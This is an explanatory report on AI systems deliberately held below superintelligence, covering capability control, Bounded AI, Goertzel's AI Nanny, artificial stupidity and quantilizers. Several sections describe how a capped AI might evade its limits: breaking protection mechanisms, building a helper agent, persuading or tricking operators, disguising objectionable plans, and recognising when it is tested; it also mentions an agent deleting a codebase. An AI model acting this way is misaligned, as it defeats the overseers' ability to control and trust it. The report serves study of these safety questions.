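# AI systems built with the capacity for superintelligence and deliberately held below it

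## What it means to hold an AI system below what it could become

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking. Several large companies are trying to build it. A smaller body of work concerns systems that could become superintelligent, or that already outdo people in some respects, but that their makers deliberately keep from going further. The idea appears in philosophical designs, laboratory experiments, commercial products and a draft treaty. Its proponents hope to get much of the benefit of very capable machines without having to trust a machine that nobody could overrule.

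These systems have no settled name. "Proto-superintelligent" is a handy label, but it has no standard definition. It is useful when limited to systems whose design could support superintelligence but whose makers deliberately hold them below it. This excludes systems that fall short of superintelligence without anyone holding them back.

### Superintelligence, and the trouble with "below"

The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom distinguished three forms, and volunteer editors at the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, have summarized each in a sentence. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at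 least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains.

Speed, collective and quality superintelligence call for different limits. A cap on running speed would hold back a speed superintelligence but do little to limit a quality one. A cap on each model's ability would not prevent collective superintelligence, since thousands of modest copies could still work together.

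What counts as superintelligence also depends on whom the system has to outperform. Outperforming any one person is a fairly low bar, since humanity as a whole already does that. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, sets a much higher one. Under its definition, a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would work perhaps ten times faster. It would have to do this across virtually all tasks. This excludes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

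Genewein and colleagues also treat intelligence as a continuum. They borrow the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can calculate that score for a real system, and they use it only to show that human-level AI and superintelligence are regions on a scale with no sharp line between them. Two engineers could therefore look at the same system and honestly disagree about whether it is below superintelligence. A limit that someone can check has to specify something narrower, such as a subject the system knows nothing about, an action it cannot take or a maximum number of arithmetic operations.

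### Realised and latent capability

The motor of an ordinary electric bicycle in the European Union stops helping the rider at 25 kilometres an hour. Many of these motors could keep helping well past that speed, but a controller cuts the power. The bicycle's realised capability is what it does as sold, and its latent capability is what it would do after a few hours' work with a tuning kit. The cut-off is a capability limit, a deliberate measure that keeps realised capability below latent capability or keeps latent capability from growing.

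An AI system's realised capability is what it does as its makers have built, configured and deployed it. Its latent capability is what it could do after changes within reach, such as further training, more computation, better tools or the removal of safeguards. For example, what Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed markedly stronger cyber capabilities in 2026, can do depends on how it is set up and trained. With the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), it can do more when given a tool for running code and plenty of time than in a plain chat window. The model could do still more if someone trained it to stop refusing requests.

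The gap between realised and latent capability can be wide and can close quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56 per cent on a test of doctoral-level science questions. Within months, OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 to work through long chains of reasoning before answering, and they scored 78 and 88 per cent. Human experts average 70 per cent, according to *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). Much of the improvement came from giving the models more time to reason and training them to use it.

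A system's latent capability also grows even when nobody modifies it, because more changes become feasible. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, so a limit that holds only because nobody can afford to run the system that way is temporary.

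### What a maker can limit

Aguirre offers the most useful scheme. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is the common term for AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and he reads its initials as three separate properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). People have all three at a high level, and he argues that the gravest risks come from machines that do too. More than a hundred contributors from thirteen countries adopted the same scheme in research priorities that came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026.

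Some familiar systems have only one of the properties. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but neither intelligent nor general, and Aguirre puts an auction-bidding bot in the same class. AlphaFold predicts protein structures extremely well but does nothing else. A small language model can discuss any topic, but not very well.

Systems that lack only one of the three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) are closer to the subject. A future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver would be autonomous and intelligent, but it would have so little generality that the Singapore group considers the risk of losing control of it negligible. An "oracle", which answers questions on any subject but takes no actions, would be general and intelligent but not autonomous. A personal assistant that runs errands across many parts of someone's life with modest skill would be general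 and autonomous but not very intelligent. Aguirre wants developers to face strict liability (responsibility for harm whether or not anyone was at fault) for systems that combine all three properties, and milder rules for systems that lack one.

Aguirre points out a weakness in his own map, which is that pushing very hard on any one property tends to raise the other two. An extremely general and capable question-answerer may be easy to turn into an agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. Someone only has to ask it what to do next, do that, and ask again. A missing property therefore counts as a limit only if something keeps it missing. Aguirre suggests training models with stunted planning ability, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do, but he only sketches these ideas.

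The list also includes resources (computation, money, memory, network access and running time) and self-modification, the ability of a system to change its own code or train its successor. Limits on resources are blunt, but people can count resources, which is why treaty proposals start with computation. Self-modification is hard to restrict, because a ban on a model rewriting its own weights does not stop it from writing the software tools around itself or producing the text on which its makers train the next model. Aguirre already saw early forms of both in 2025.

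### Where the limit sits

A manufacturer can keep a bicycle slow by giving it a weak motor, or a strong motor with a cut-off. Both bicycles do 25 on the road, but only the one with the strong motor could reach 50 with a tuning kit. There are more places to limit an AI system than a bicycle.

Developers can limit a system through its architecture. Aguirre favours composite systems, in which several components work together in ways that people can follow and no component comes near general intelligence by itself. Developers can also leave a dangerous subject out of the training data. Finally, they can change the weights of a finished model by training it to refuse certain requests or by trying to suppress knowledge it has already absorbed. Suppressing knowledge in this way is called unlearning, and the Singapore group reports that making it robust remains a persistent challenge.

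The limit can also be set in deployment, through filters on inputs and outputs, rules about who gets access, and sandboxes that confine an agent to a closed computing environment. In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, the kind of accident sandboxes are meant to contain. Finally, the limit can be built into hardware. Aguirre describes chips that run a model only while they receive a licence signal, so withholding the signal turns the model off. Other chips could enforce a maximum running speed, or produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computation used in a training run.

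Who can undo a limit depends largely on where the limit is located. Anyone with a copy of the weights can drop a deployment filter at once, because the filter is not part of the model. Removing trained refusals takes some further training. Restoring missing knowledge takes more work, since someone has to find the material and put it back. A hardware limit constrains even someone who has the weights, unless they have other chips. Aguirre would have regulators assume that people will remove every guardrail they can from widely available models. But the company that set the limits is best placed to undo nearly all of them, and most of the technical obstacles it would face are small.

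### Stunting, and the docile machine

The worry predates the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

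Good's proviso requires the machine to tell people how to control it, so they must rely on its docility before they know how to control it. Holding a system below superintelligence is one way to avoid this problem. The makers keep the machine at a level where their own understanding is enough to control it, rather than relying on its docility beyond that level.

Bostrom gave the alternatives their standard names, motivation selection and capability control. The first tries to shape what an AI system wants, and the second tries to restrict what it can do. The philosopher John Danaher, who summarised the argument in 2014 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), stresses that either kind of measure has to be in place before a system becomes superintelligent. Afterwards, the system could have a decisive advantage over people and may be impossible to constrain.

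There are four kinds of capability control. Boxing puts the system in an environment where it cannot do harm. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that harmless behaviour serves its purposes. Tripwires detect an attempted breach and react to it. Stunting is the closest to this report's subject, because it reduces the system's internal capabilities, which boxing leaves intact.

Bostrom thought it hard to find a level of stunting at which a system is useful but cannot improve itself without limit, according to a reader's comment in the LessWrong discussion *Superintelligence 13: Capability control methods*. Nobody has a reason to run a system that is stunted too much, but one that is stunted too little may be able to undo the stunting. Bostrom regarded capability control as a supplement to motivation selection at best, and in practice the two often overlap. Trained refusal, for example,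 restricts what a model does by changing how it is disposed to respond. The Scientist AI design also fits both categories, because it aims to remove goals and leave understanding in place.

### The Goldilocks zone

In a 2025 proposal they called Bounded AI, two researchers conjectured that people can safely get the key benefits of superintelligence from AI systems whose abilities stay within a "Goldilocks zone". They picture a space with one dimension for each thing a system can do, such as folding proteins, writing software or persuading people. The zone's floor is the point at which systems begin to deliver a significant share of what people hope to get from superintelligence. Combinations of abilities that would give a system unbounded effects that nobody could interrupt set the ceiling. Systems within the zone would have spiky profiles, very strong on some dimensions and deliberately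 weak on the ones that would make that strength dangerous.

A system counts as Bounded AI only if its specification alone is enough to conclude that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage. The specification must state how large the system's effects can get inside and outside its intended domain, and how reliably people can interrupt them in each case. The bounds outside the domain have to be tighter, because operators have less control there. The less certain a bound is, the stronger the assurance must be that people can interrupt the effects. Someone must also understand the domain well enough to write the specification, which excludes poorly understood fields where the potential harm is large. The proposal therefore excludes automating AI safety research, apart from subtasks that people can oversee or verify.

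AlphaFold is the proposers' best example, and a good one, because it is a real scientific tool that will not cause an existential catastrophe on its own. The case for anything broader rests on observations from early 2025. OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but failed to play perfect noughts and crosses, which suggested that machines are more likely than people to be strong in one ability and weak in another. Language models also needed a lot of manual adaptation before they were useful in a new job. The proposers did not claim that either fact would last, and the second has held up poorly. Genewein and colleagues list the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks among the achievements of 2026. They still expect uneven profiles of ability, so the first observation may hold up better. But unevenness that happens to exist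 supports the proposal much less than a way to impose and maintain it would.

The zone also looks narrowest where people most want it. The proposers call these areas high-risk domains and give medical research, psychotherapy and software for life-critical systems as examples. In these domains, the skills that do great good are hard to separate from the skills that do great harm. Designing a drug, for instance, requires a fair amount of knowledge about poisons.

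A commenter also objected that someone else will build the unlimited version. Convincing the leading companies would not be enough, the commenter argued, because progress will soon put powerful systems within reach of many actors. The commenter added that a world reasonable enough to stop at bounded systems would not be rushing ahead in the first place. The respondent answered that how people weigh the risks depends partly on what kind of AI they already have, so good bounded systems might change their judgment, but did not claim this would be easy.

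The objection shows that a limit on one system protects the world only if others accept limits too, though it does not show that a bounded system would fail to stay bounded. The commenter suggested aiming bounded systems at a "pivotal act", a single intervention big enough to stop anyone from building dangerous systems, and the proposer agreed that the idea was something in this direction. But a system strong enough to halt everyone else's projects must be very near the capability limit, if not above it.

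### Three questions for every case

Holding an AI system below what it could become requires a specification of what is limited, precise enough to determine whether the system meets it. "It outputs only moves in Go" is precise enough, while "It is not too intelligent" is too vague, for the same reasons that superintelligence is hard to define.

Verification means showing by proof, test or inspection that a system meets its specification. Aguirre argues that a guarantee should give a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Tests alone have trouble meeting this standard because they reveal only what testers manage to draw out, an effort known as elicitation, and because some models now recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that its tests of Claude 4.6 could not give reliable evidence about the model's alignment because the model so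 often remarked that it was being tested.

More efficient algorithms and commercial pressure could both break the limit as systems scale. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: 1.5 times more computation per dollar, 2.5 times more investment and algorithms 3 times more efficient. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in effective computing power. They warn that all three factors are uncertain, but if algorithms kept improving at that rate, a limit set as a fixed amount of computation would, after five years, allow capabilities that once took more than 200 times as much. Even if the limit still works, a company can lift it once a rival's unlimited product starts taking its customers.

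## Two early proposals: Goertzel's AI Nanny and "artificial stupidity"

When a company holds back its own system, its rivals can still build more capable ones. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) suggested using the held-back system to control the rivals. He imagined a machine somewhat cleverer than people that would watch over the whole planet, stop anyone from building dangerous technology, and step down within 200 years. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) is a much more modest proposal, for a machine that, like Goertzel's, nobody has built. A small memory, slow processing and a set of human biases would keep it no more capable than an average person.

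### The Nanny and its rules

Goertzel expected a "Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence runs far ahead of people and the future becomes close to unpredictable. He wanted to delay it because he thought nobody knew how to make it go well. The best-known plan was "Friendly AI", advocated by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky hoped to design a system that would keep human-friendly goals while it rewrote itself into something vastly superhuman. Goertzel thought this would require astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science, whereas a Nanny would require only very hard engineering. He guessed that people could build one in a couple of decades if they really tried.

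The Nanny would have access to surveillance systems all over the world, command a huge number of robots, and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation. It would choose whichever actions it calculated would best serve an explicit list of goals. Goertzel put seven things on the list:

- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own general intelligence
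- a duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a duty to help end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful goods
- a duty to prevent any technology that would stop it from carrying out its other goals
- a strong inhibition against doing things with results that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance
- a duty to listen when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals

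Only the rule about rapid changes limits capability. The rule against changing goals protects that limit, since a machine that could edit its goals could remove the limit. With a handover date, the arrangement only delays the Singularity, but Goertzel did not insist on a date. In a follow-up paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he allowed for a Nanny that prevents the Singularity permanently. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested that if no Singularity comes in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or human-level machines will have given up trying to build one.

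Goertzel called the Nanny "mildly superhuman", by which he meant roughly "as far above humans as humans are above apes". When he considered whether it could spot someone secretly building a smarter machine, he compared it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. A machine that far above people would very likely count as a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, and perhaps under Google DeepMind's much stricter one as well. So the Nanny's makers would hold it below what it could become, but well above the human level. *First human upload as AI Nanny* also objects that Goertzel's Nanny is still superintelligent and hard to control, and proposes giving the job to an AI that differs less from a human being.

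### The five premises

Goertzel rested his case on five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and head off disasters.
4. A Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would very probably bring about a good Singularity.
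5. A permanent or very long-term constraint on new technology is undesirable.

He described the last one as a value judgement and the others as empirical claims that seemed likely to him but not certain. The permanent Nanny of 2012 is hard to reconcile with the value judgement. Halting some technology is the Nanny's job, so when he claimed that nobody can halt technology, he must have meant that people cannot do it unaided. He doubted that governments could enforce even a selective ban, since regulators are slow and a country that stopped would give the others an opportunity.

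Installing the Nanny would require either closer cooperation between the most powerful governments than existed in 2011 or one party acting without consulting the others. Goertzel found both conceivable but preferred an open, international and democratic project, partly because that would make it harder for the developers to add a secret override that made the machine obey only them.

### What the cap leaves unsolved

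The proposal depends mostly on the premise that a Nanny is much easier to build, and readers attacked that premise at once. *LINK* (Althaus, 2011) presented the proposal to LessWrong users, and the most careful reply came from a commenter, jimrandomh, who agreed that freezing an AI's intelligence is probably a good safeguard for a short while, during development and testing. But jimrandomh argued that a capped mind with full control of the world has most of the difficulties of an uncapped one. This seems right, because a mistake in the Nanny's goals would affect every country and people could do little to resist it.

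Goals can also drift when nobody edits them, because the world changes and so do the concepts a machine uses to describe it. The Nanny has to help abolish involuntary death. Suppose that in its ninetieth year people start copying their minds into computers. The list of goals doesn't specify whether deleting a copy counts as a death, and the Nanny's answer would change its behaviour a great deal without any change to its code.

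The commenter also found weaknesses in the safeguards. Whether people object to a plan depends heavily on how someone presents it, and the Nanny would present its own plans. It could split an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces, or choose one too complicated for anybody to follow. After decades of good service, most people might trust it enough to object to nothing. The duty to listen to corrections has the opposite weakness because a machine that accepts good corrections may also accept bad ones from someone persuasive. The more intelligent AI that is supposed to take over would be the kind of technology the Nanny has to prevent, so preparing the handover would break another rule. Carl Shulman, another commenter, suggested that Goertzel probably meant to ban only unauthorised work. That would remove the contradiction, but someone would have to decide who gets authorisation.

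According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon thought that building a safe AI Nanny would require solving most if not all of the problems of Friendly AI. Vladimir Nesov went further and thought a Nanny even harder to build than Friendly AI, because its makers face the usual problems and must also get one specific wish right.

Goertzel had already heard a version of this objection and found it wholly implausible. He replied that the Nanny avoids the hard problem of keeping goals stable through radical self-modification. He is partly right. A cap on growth spares the makers from having to preserve the goals through a long series of rewrites, but it doesn't help them state the goals correctly, and Goertzel admitted that he had no perfect solution to that. He relied on the duty to listen, while granting that the Nanny might misread that duty as well. He also wanted people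 to get a feel for the machine before giving it too much power, but he proposed no test. He answered only "Oops" to the possibility that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after the Nanny took over, when nobody could undo the mistake.

Goertzel did not say what rate of improvement would count as "rapidly", and he had no scale on which to measure one. If such a scale existed and the Nanny's score rose by 2 per cent a year, hardly anyone would notice the change, but after 200 years the score would be more than fifty times as high. At 5 per cent a year it would be more than 17,000 times as high. The Nanny might therefore follow the rule every year and still end up far above its starting level.

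The 200-year limit is no firmer. Another LessWrong reader, Richard Kennaway, pointed out that Britain's income tax, introduced in 1842, is still a temporary measure that expires every year and has to be renewed by Parliament. Goertzel himself suggested launching the Nanny again if the 200 years ran out with the hard problems unsolved.

### Would a capped machine try to remove the cap?

Any design that forbids self-improvement has to deal with an argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2009) gave a short version in *AGI-08 Talk*, using a chess-playing robot as his example. A system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal can, once it is capable enough, change its own software or hardware. A better chess algorithm would help the robot in every later game, so few other actions are worth as much. Almost any other goal would also give a system that can plan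 ahead a reason to improve itself.

Omohundro (2008) expected barriers to self-modification to fail for the same reason. If modifying itself serves a system's goal, the system has a reason to get around whatever prevents it. In his example, a system that cannot change its own machine code would have a reason to break the protection mechanism or, if that proved impossible, to persuade or trick a human operator into making the change. He predicted "an arms race of measures and countermeasures".

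Goertzel put the restraint among the system's goals, an approach Omohundro also considered. If a designer gives a system a "revulsion" to changing its own source code, the system might build a second agent to do the forbidden computation, or write a new layer of software on top of the old one and improve only the new layer. Omohundro thought a designer could block any particular route, but not all of them. He concluded that it was better to accept self-improvement and work on making its results good, and he later proposed a scaffolding strategy for doing so in safe steps.

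Goertzel called Omohundro's paper an instant classic but replied that its arguments are "mainly evolutionary" and apply to an AI competing for survival against others of about equal power. The Nanny would have no equals and would be instructed to prevent any from emerging.

This reply mostly fails. Omohundro does explain how irrational behaviour is a disadvantage in markets and natural selection, but he adds that a self-improving AI would have reason to remove its weaknesses even if no competitor were exploiting them. Having a goal is enough to give an AI a reason to improve. For example, the Nanny has to end disease, and it would do so sooner if it were cleverer.

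Goertzel had a better defence available, but he used it against a different objection. If the inhibition against getting smarter is truly one of the machine's goals, then getting smarter doesn't serve its goals, and it has no reason to look for a way round the inhibition. Omohundro partly supports this, since he argues that systems will generally protect their goals. (He allows a few odd exceptions, such as a machine that adopts a taste for revenge to deter attackers.) The remaining question is whether the inhibition is worded to cover everything it needs to. Goertzel's forbids rapid changes to the Nanny's "general intelligence", and building a separate, smarter assistant would not obviously break it.

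Omohundro's argument concerns idealised agents, and others have drawn a different conclusion from similar premises. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear its more capable successors, much as people do. Omohundro also noticed this danger, and expected systems to study themselves closely before changing anything, because a small error in their goals would ruin their whole future. Salib's argument is somewhat reassuring about machines that can't tell what an improved version would do. It is much less reassuring about a machine that can reliably pass on its goals, which a mind as far above people as people are above apes might well learn to do.

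### A stricter rule: known algorithms and no self-improvement

Yudkowsky's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a powerful AI that people have built entirely from algorithms they understand and that does not modify itself to any great extent. This leaves less room for interpretation than the AI Nanny's limit, which rules out only rapid self-modification. The system would get its power from scale, for instance by running on one of the largest computing clusters in the world. Its builders would constantly monitor its processes and the problems it was working on. These restrictions would make several hard problems much simpler, such as keeping the system's goals stable and limiting its dangerous abilities.

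A machine prevented from improving itself gives up whatever capability it might have gained, and nobody knows how large that gain would be. If it's large, a project that accepts this restriction will lose to one that doesn't. This is one reason MIRI did not limit its research to such designs.

Intending to build a machine that doesn't improve itself isn't enough either. People cannot rewrite their brains, but they invented calculators because they disliked doing arithmetic in their heads. A machine whose way of thinking served its goals badly might do something similar with whatever tools were available, and supervisors would catch most attempts but perhaps not all. The entry proposes keeping the system's way of thinking close to the one it would choose.

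Participants in a long exchange under the entry debated whether the rule identifies a distinct activity. One saw no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems doing AI design, which engineers already do with powerful software tools. This participant argued that if people can control one year's systems, letting those systems help design the next year's adds no great new difficulty. The reply was that machines will probably become good at designing other machines long before they become any good at controlling them. On this view, the rule's boundary is the point where people stop understanding what is going on. A neural network in training "improves itself" in a sense, but by a procedure its makers know.

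That is a sensible place to draw the line, but it is hard to locate in practice. The people who train a large language model know the training algorithm completely but understand little of what the model has learned. Whether the model counts as a "known algorithm" therefore depends on whether the term refers to the training algorithm or to what the model has learned.

### Human-sized hardware

Trazzi and Yampolskiy started instead with quantities that an inspector could measure on a machine. Programmers had been making computers stupid on purpose for years. Alan Turing observed in 1950 that a machine meant to pass for human would have to get some of its sums wrong. Game designers make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot so the player can see where the attack is coming from without being harmed. Google's Duplex, a telephone assistant shown in 2018, said "uh" while booking an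 appointment. Trazzi and Yampolskiy call an AI "artificially stupid" at a task when its designers have deliberately limited it to match human ability, and they proposed using such limits for safety.

They took estimates of what a human brain can do and suggested limits to go with them.

| Resource | Human estimate | Suggested limit for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | At most 10¹⁵ bits | About 10 Mb (10⁷ bits); anything over 10 Gb is "unsafe" |
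| Working memory | About seven items, give or take two | Two or three 64-bit pointers to stored items |
| Time to process a complex image | Up to 100 milliseconds | An artificial delay, longer for larger and more complex images |
| Time to make a choice | Grows with the information in the options | The same relationship |
| Operations per second | At most 10¹⁷ | No more than a human brain performs |
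| Clock speed | Neurons peak at about 200 cycles a second | No figure |

The storage estimate comes from counting synapses, the connections between neurons. A hundred billion neurons with about five thousand connections each, at one bit per connection, give 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, somewhat under 10¹⁵. The rule about choices copies Hick's law, a finding from psychology that decision time rises linearly with the entropy of the options. Choosing among eight equally likely options involves three bits and among sixteen involves four, so each doubling of the options adds the same delay.

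They decided against limiting clock speed to the human level. A modern processor ticks about ten million times faster than a neuron fires, but the brain does far more in parallel, so a computer slowed to the brain's pace of around ten cycles a second might not be able to think in real time.

The suggested storage is a hundred million times smaller than the brain estimate. Trazzi and Yampolskiy reasoned that a well-designed machine could store knowledge far more concisely than a brain does, and they cited Turing as saying that 10⁷ bits would be enough to pass his test. In the passage they quote, Turing wrote only that 10⁷ bits was practicable with the equipment of 1950, and that he would be surprised if the test needed more than 10⁹. The upper figure of 10 Gb is meant to keep the machine from carrying a complete copy of Wikipedia, which they put at 12 Gb of compressed text.

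Neither figure looks right today. A language model with seven billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 14 gigabytes. The rule would class it as unsafe, though it is small by current standards and nowhere near superintelligent. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledged that a machine under such heavy constraints might not achieve general intelligence.

The estimates of the brain's computing power are unreliable too. In 2018, Trazzi and Yampolskiy quoted a figure of 100 million instructions a second for reproducing everything a human brain does. *Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020), a shorter journal version, gives the same estimate as 100 million million. Even the corrected number is a thousand times lower than the 10¹⁷ that appears beside it. The 2020 article ends with a reasonable call for standardised data on human limits, since the proposal can't be precise without them.

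They had also given a reason in 2018 to think that the limits of human thought can't be completely specified. A program with a full description of which questions people can answer, how quickly and with what mistakes could pass any Turing test, so writing that description is at least as hard as building a machine that can imitate human thought. The remaining option is to set rough limits on particular resources.

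### A slow machine can still be a better thinker

Even with perfect figures, a cap on operations would limit only speed. Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that a machine with limited hardware could think at a human pace and still be qualitatively superintelligent. Evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks, and it does not necessarily use its operations efficiently, so a better-organised mind could do more with the same number. They conclude that the cap is insufficient alone, and they assume that other limits, in software, will keep the machine from becoming qualitatively superior, upgrading its own hardware or buying computing power online.

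Much then depends on the software. To prevent self-improvement, they suggest a hard-coded command not to rewrite its own code, or encryption of the source code. The machine might still persuade a person to make the change. They answer that it would be at most as intelligent as a human, so it would lack the superhuman persuasiveness needed. This answer is close to circular, since the machine stays at the human level only if the software limits hold. They also overestimate how well people resist persuasion, since people of ordinary intelligence talk others into unwise things every day.

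The other software measure is to build in human biases, of which Trazzi and Yampolskiy list fourteen. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long things take, would prevent the machine from successfully planning a takeover. Functional fixedness, the tendency to see only an object's usual use, would keep it from hacking things. Status quo bias would make it favour inaction, and the spotlight effect would make it overestimate how many people were watching it.

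The list is ingenious, but most of these biases could also make a system more dangerous. People who underestimate difficulties still start wars, and they do a lot of harm before they lose. Confirmation bias is supposed to lead the machine to rationalise its belief in helping people, and it would equally protect a bad belief. Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that some of the biases could produce irrational behaviour and need care. They offer no experiment in which a bias made a system safer. The 2020 article leaves out the discussion of biases and self-improvement but keeps the assumption that some software limits exist.

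Running many copies is a simpler way around the hardware limits. Trazzi and Yampolskiy mention Bostrom's collective superintelligence, but none of their limits restricts how many machines someone may run. A thousand machines of average human ability, working without sleep and sharing their results, would make a formidable organisation, and each could store a different part of Wikipedia. The owner would have a strong commercial reason to add machines, because a single one no better than an average employee isn't worth much. Limiting the total would require someone to count computers across a whole company or country, as the proposals to cap training compute do. Storage for each machine is no great obstacle either, since Trazzi and Yampolskiy estimated that enough disk space to match a human brain would cost at most about $50,000 at 2017 prices.

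### Criticism from a co-author

Yampolskiy also co-wrote the most direct published challenge to artificial stupidity, *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020). The paper compares artificial stupidity with a rival approach, "eternal creativity", and does not choose between them. Eternal creativity bases regulation on whether a system can consciously create and understand explanations, rather than on its intelligence. On this view, people can do this and no present AI can. The approach also favours enhancing the abilities of people and machines together over restricting machines, and it treats the hardware as unimportant, whereas artificial stupidity tunes the hardware to resemble a brain.

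If a machine could create explanations in this sense, nobody could predict what it would come up with, so supporters of this approach conclude that nobody could control it. They would give it rights equal to people's and hope to work out shared values with it. They add that a ban would not stop malicious developers.

The criticism of hardware limits is sound but narrow, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy had conceded much of it. The proposed replacement would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can read the capacity of a disk but there is no agreed test for conscious understanding. The rival approach also uses the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a superintelligence would differ from people only in speed and memory, which technology could equalise by improving people. If Deutsch is right, a machine limited to human speed and memory could not be qualitatively superior to a person, so those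 limits would work better than Trazzi and Yampolskiy believed.

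## Quantilizers: limiting how hard a system optimises

A machine with a human-sized memory can still do a lot of harm if it pursues a slightly wrong goal as hard as it can. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed limiting how hard the machine pursues its goal. Her design, the quantilizer, ranks a range of ordinary actions by how well they would serve its goal and picks one at random from near the top, instead of looking for the best action available. The general aim, doing well at a task without trying to do as well as possible, is called mild optimisation.

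### Why the top-scoring action is a bad choice

Engineers usually give a learning system a score to maximise, and the score is usually a little wrong. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, lists some of the results. A program learning the boat-racing game Coastrunners kept going round in a small circle to hit the same boost and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that were supposed to walk fast grew large legs and fell over. In each case the score was a good guide to ordinary behaviour but a very poor one to extreme behaviour. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable when it becomes a target.

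A maximiser, by definition, chooses the plan with the highest score. Suppose the score is accurate for 999,999 plans out of a million and wildly overrates the last one. A person choosing plans in the usual way will almost never choose the overrated one, but a maximiser that can examine all million will pick it every time. Greater intelligence makes this worse because it means searching more plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash.

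An older remedy is satisficing, which means accepting any action that scores above some threshold. But the threshold doesn't determine which of those actions the system takes, and one very effective way to clear the threshold is to build a maximiser.

### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer uses a score, a base distribution and a fraction q. The base distribution gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. If the base distribution describes a person's behaviour and q is 0.01, the action comes from the top 1% of that person's behaviour, weighted by likelihood.

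When q is 1, the system imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over the actions the base distribution contains. The limit therefore depends entirely on q, which the system's owner can change quickly.

Cheaper computing also lowers q. A rough way to build a quantilizer with q at 0.01 is to draw a hundred actions from the base distribution and keep the one that scores best. If the cost of computing falls fourfold a year, the money that buys a hundred draws today will buy about 100,000 in five years.

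### The guarantee

Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. The proof is short. Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that survive the cut had a total probability of q, and their probabilities now have to add up to 1, so each gets multiplied by 1/q. Everything below the cut gets zero, and an action that straddles the cut gets something in between. Therefore, for every action,

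Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which can be any number from zero upwards. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all the actions:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm under the base distribution. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows what c is, so it covers harms the designers never thought of.

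Taylor also showed that no other rule with this guarantee gets a higher expected score. If a rule raised an action's probability to more than 1/q times its original value, that action might be the source of all the harm, and the guarantee would fail. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within that limit by raising the probability of the top-scoring actions as far as allowed and never choosing the rest.

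Suppose one base action in a million is catastrophic. The table gives the highest risk the guarantee allows if the 1,000 decisions are independent.

| q | Highest risk per decision | Highest risk over 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
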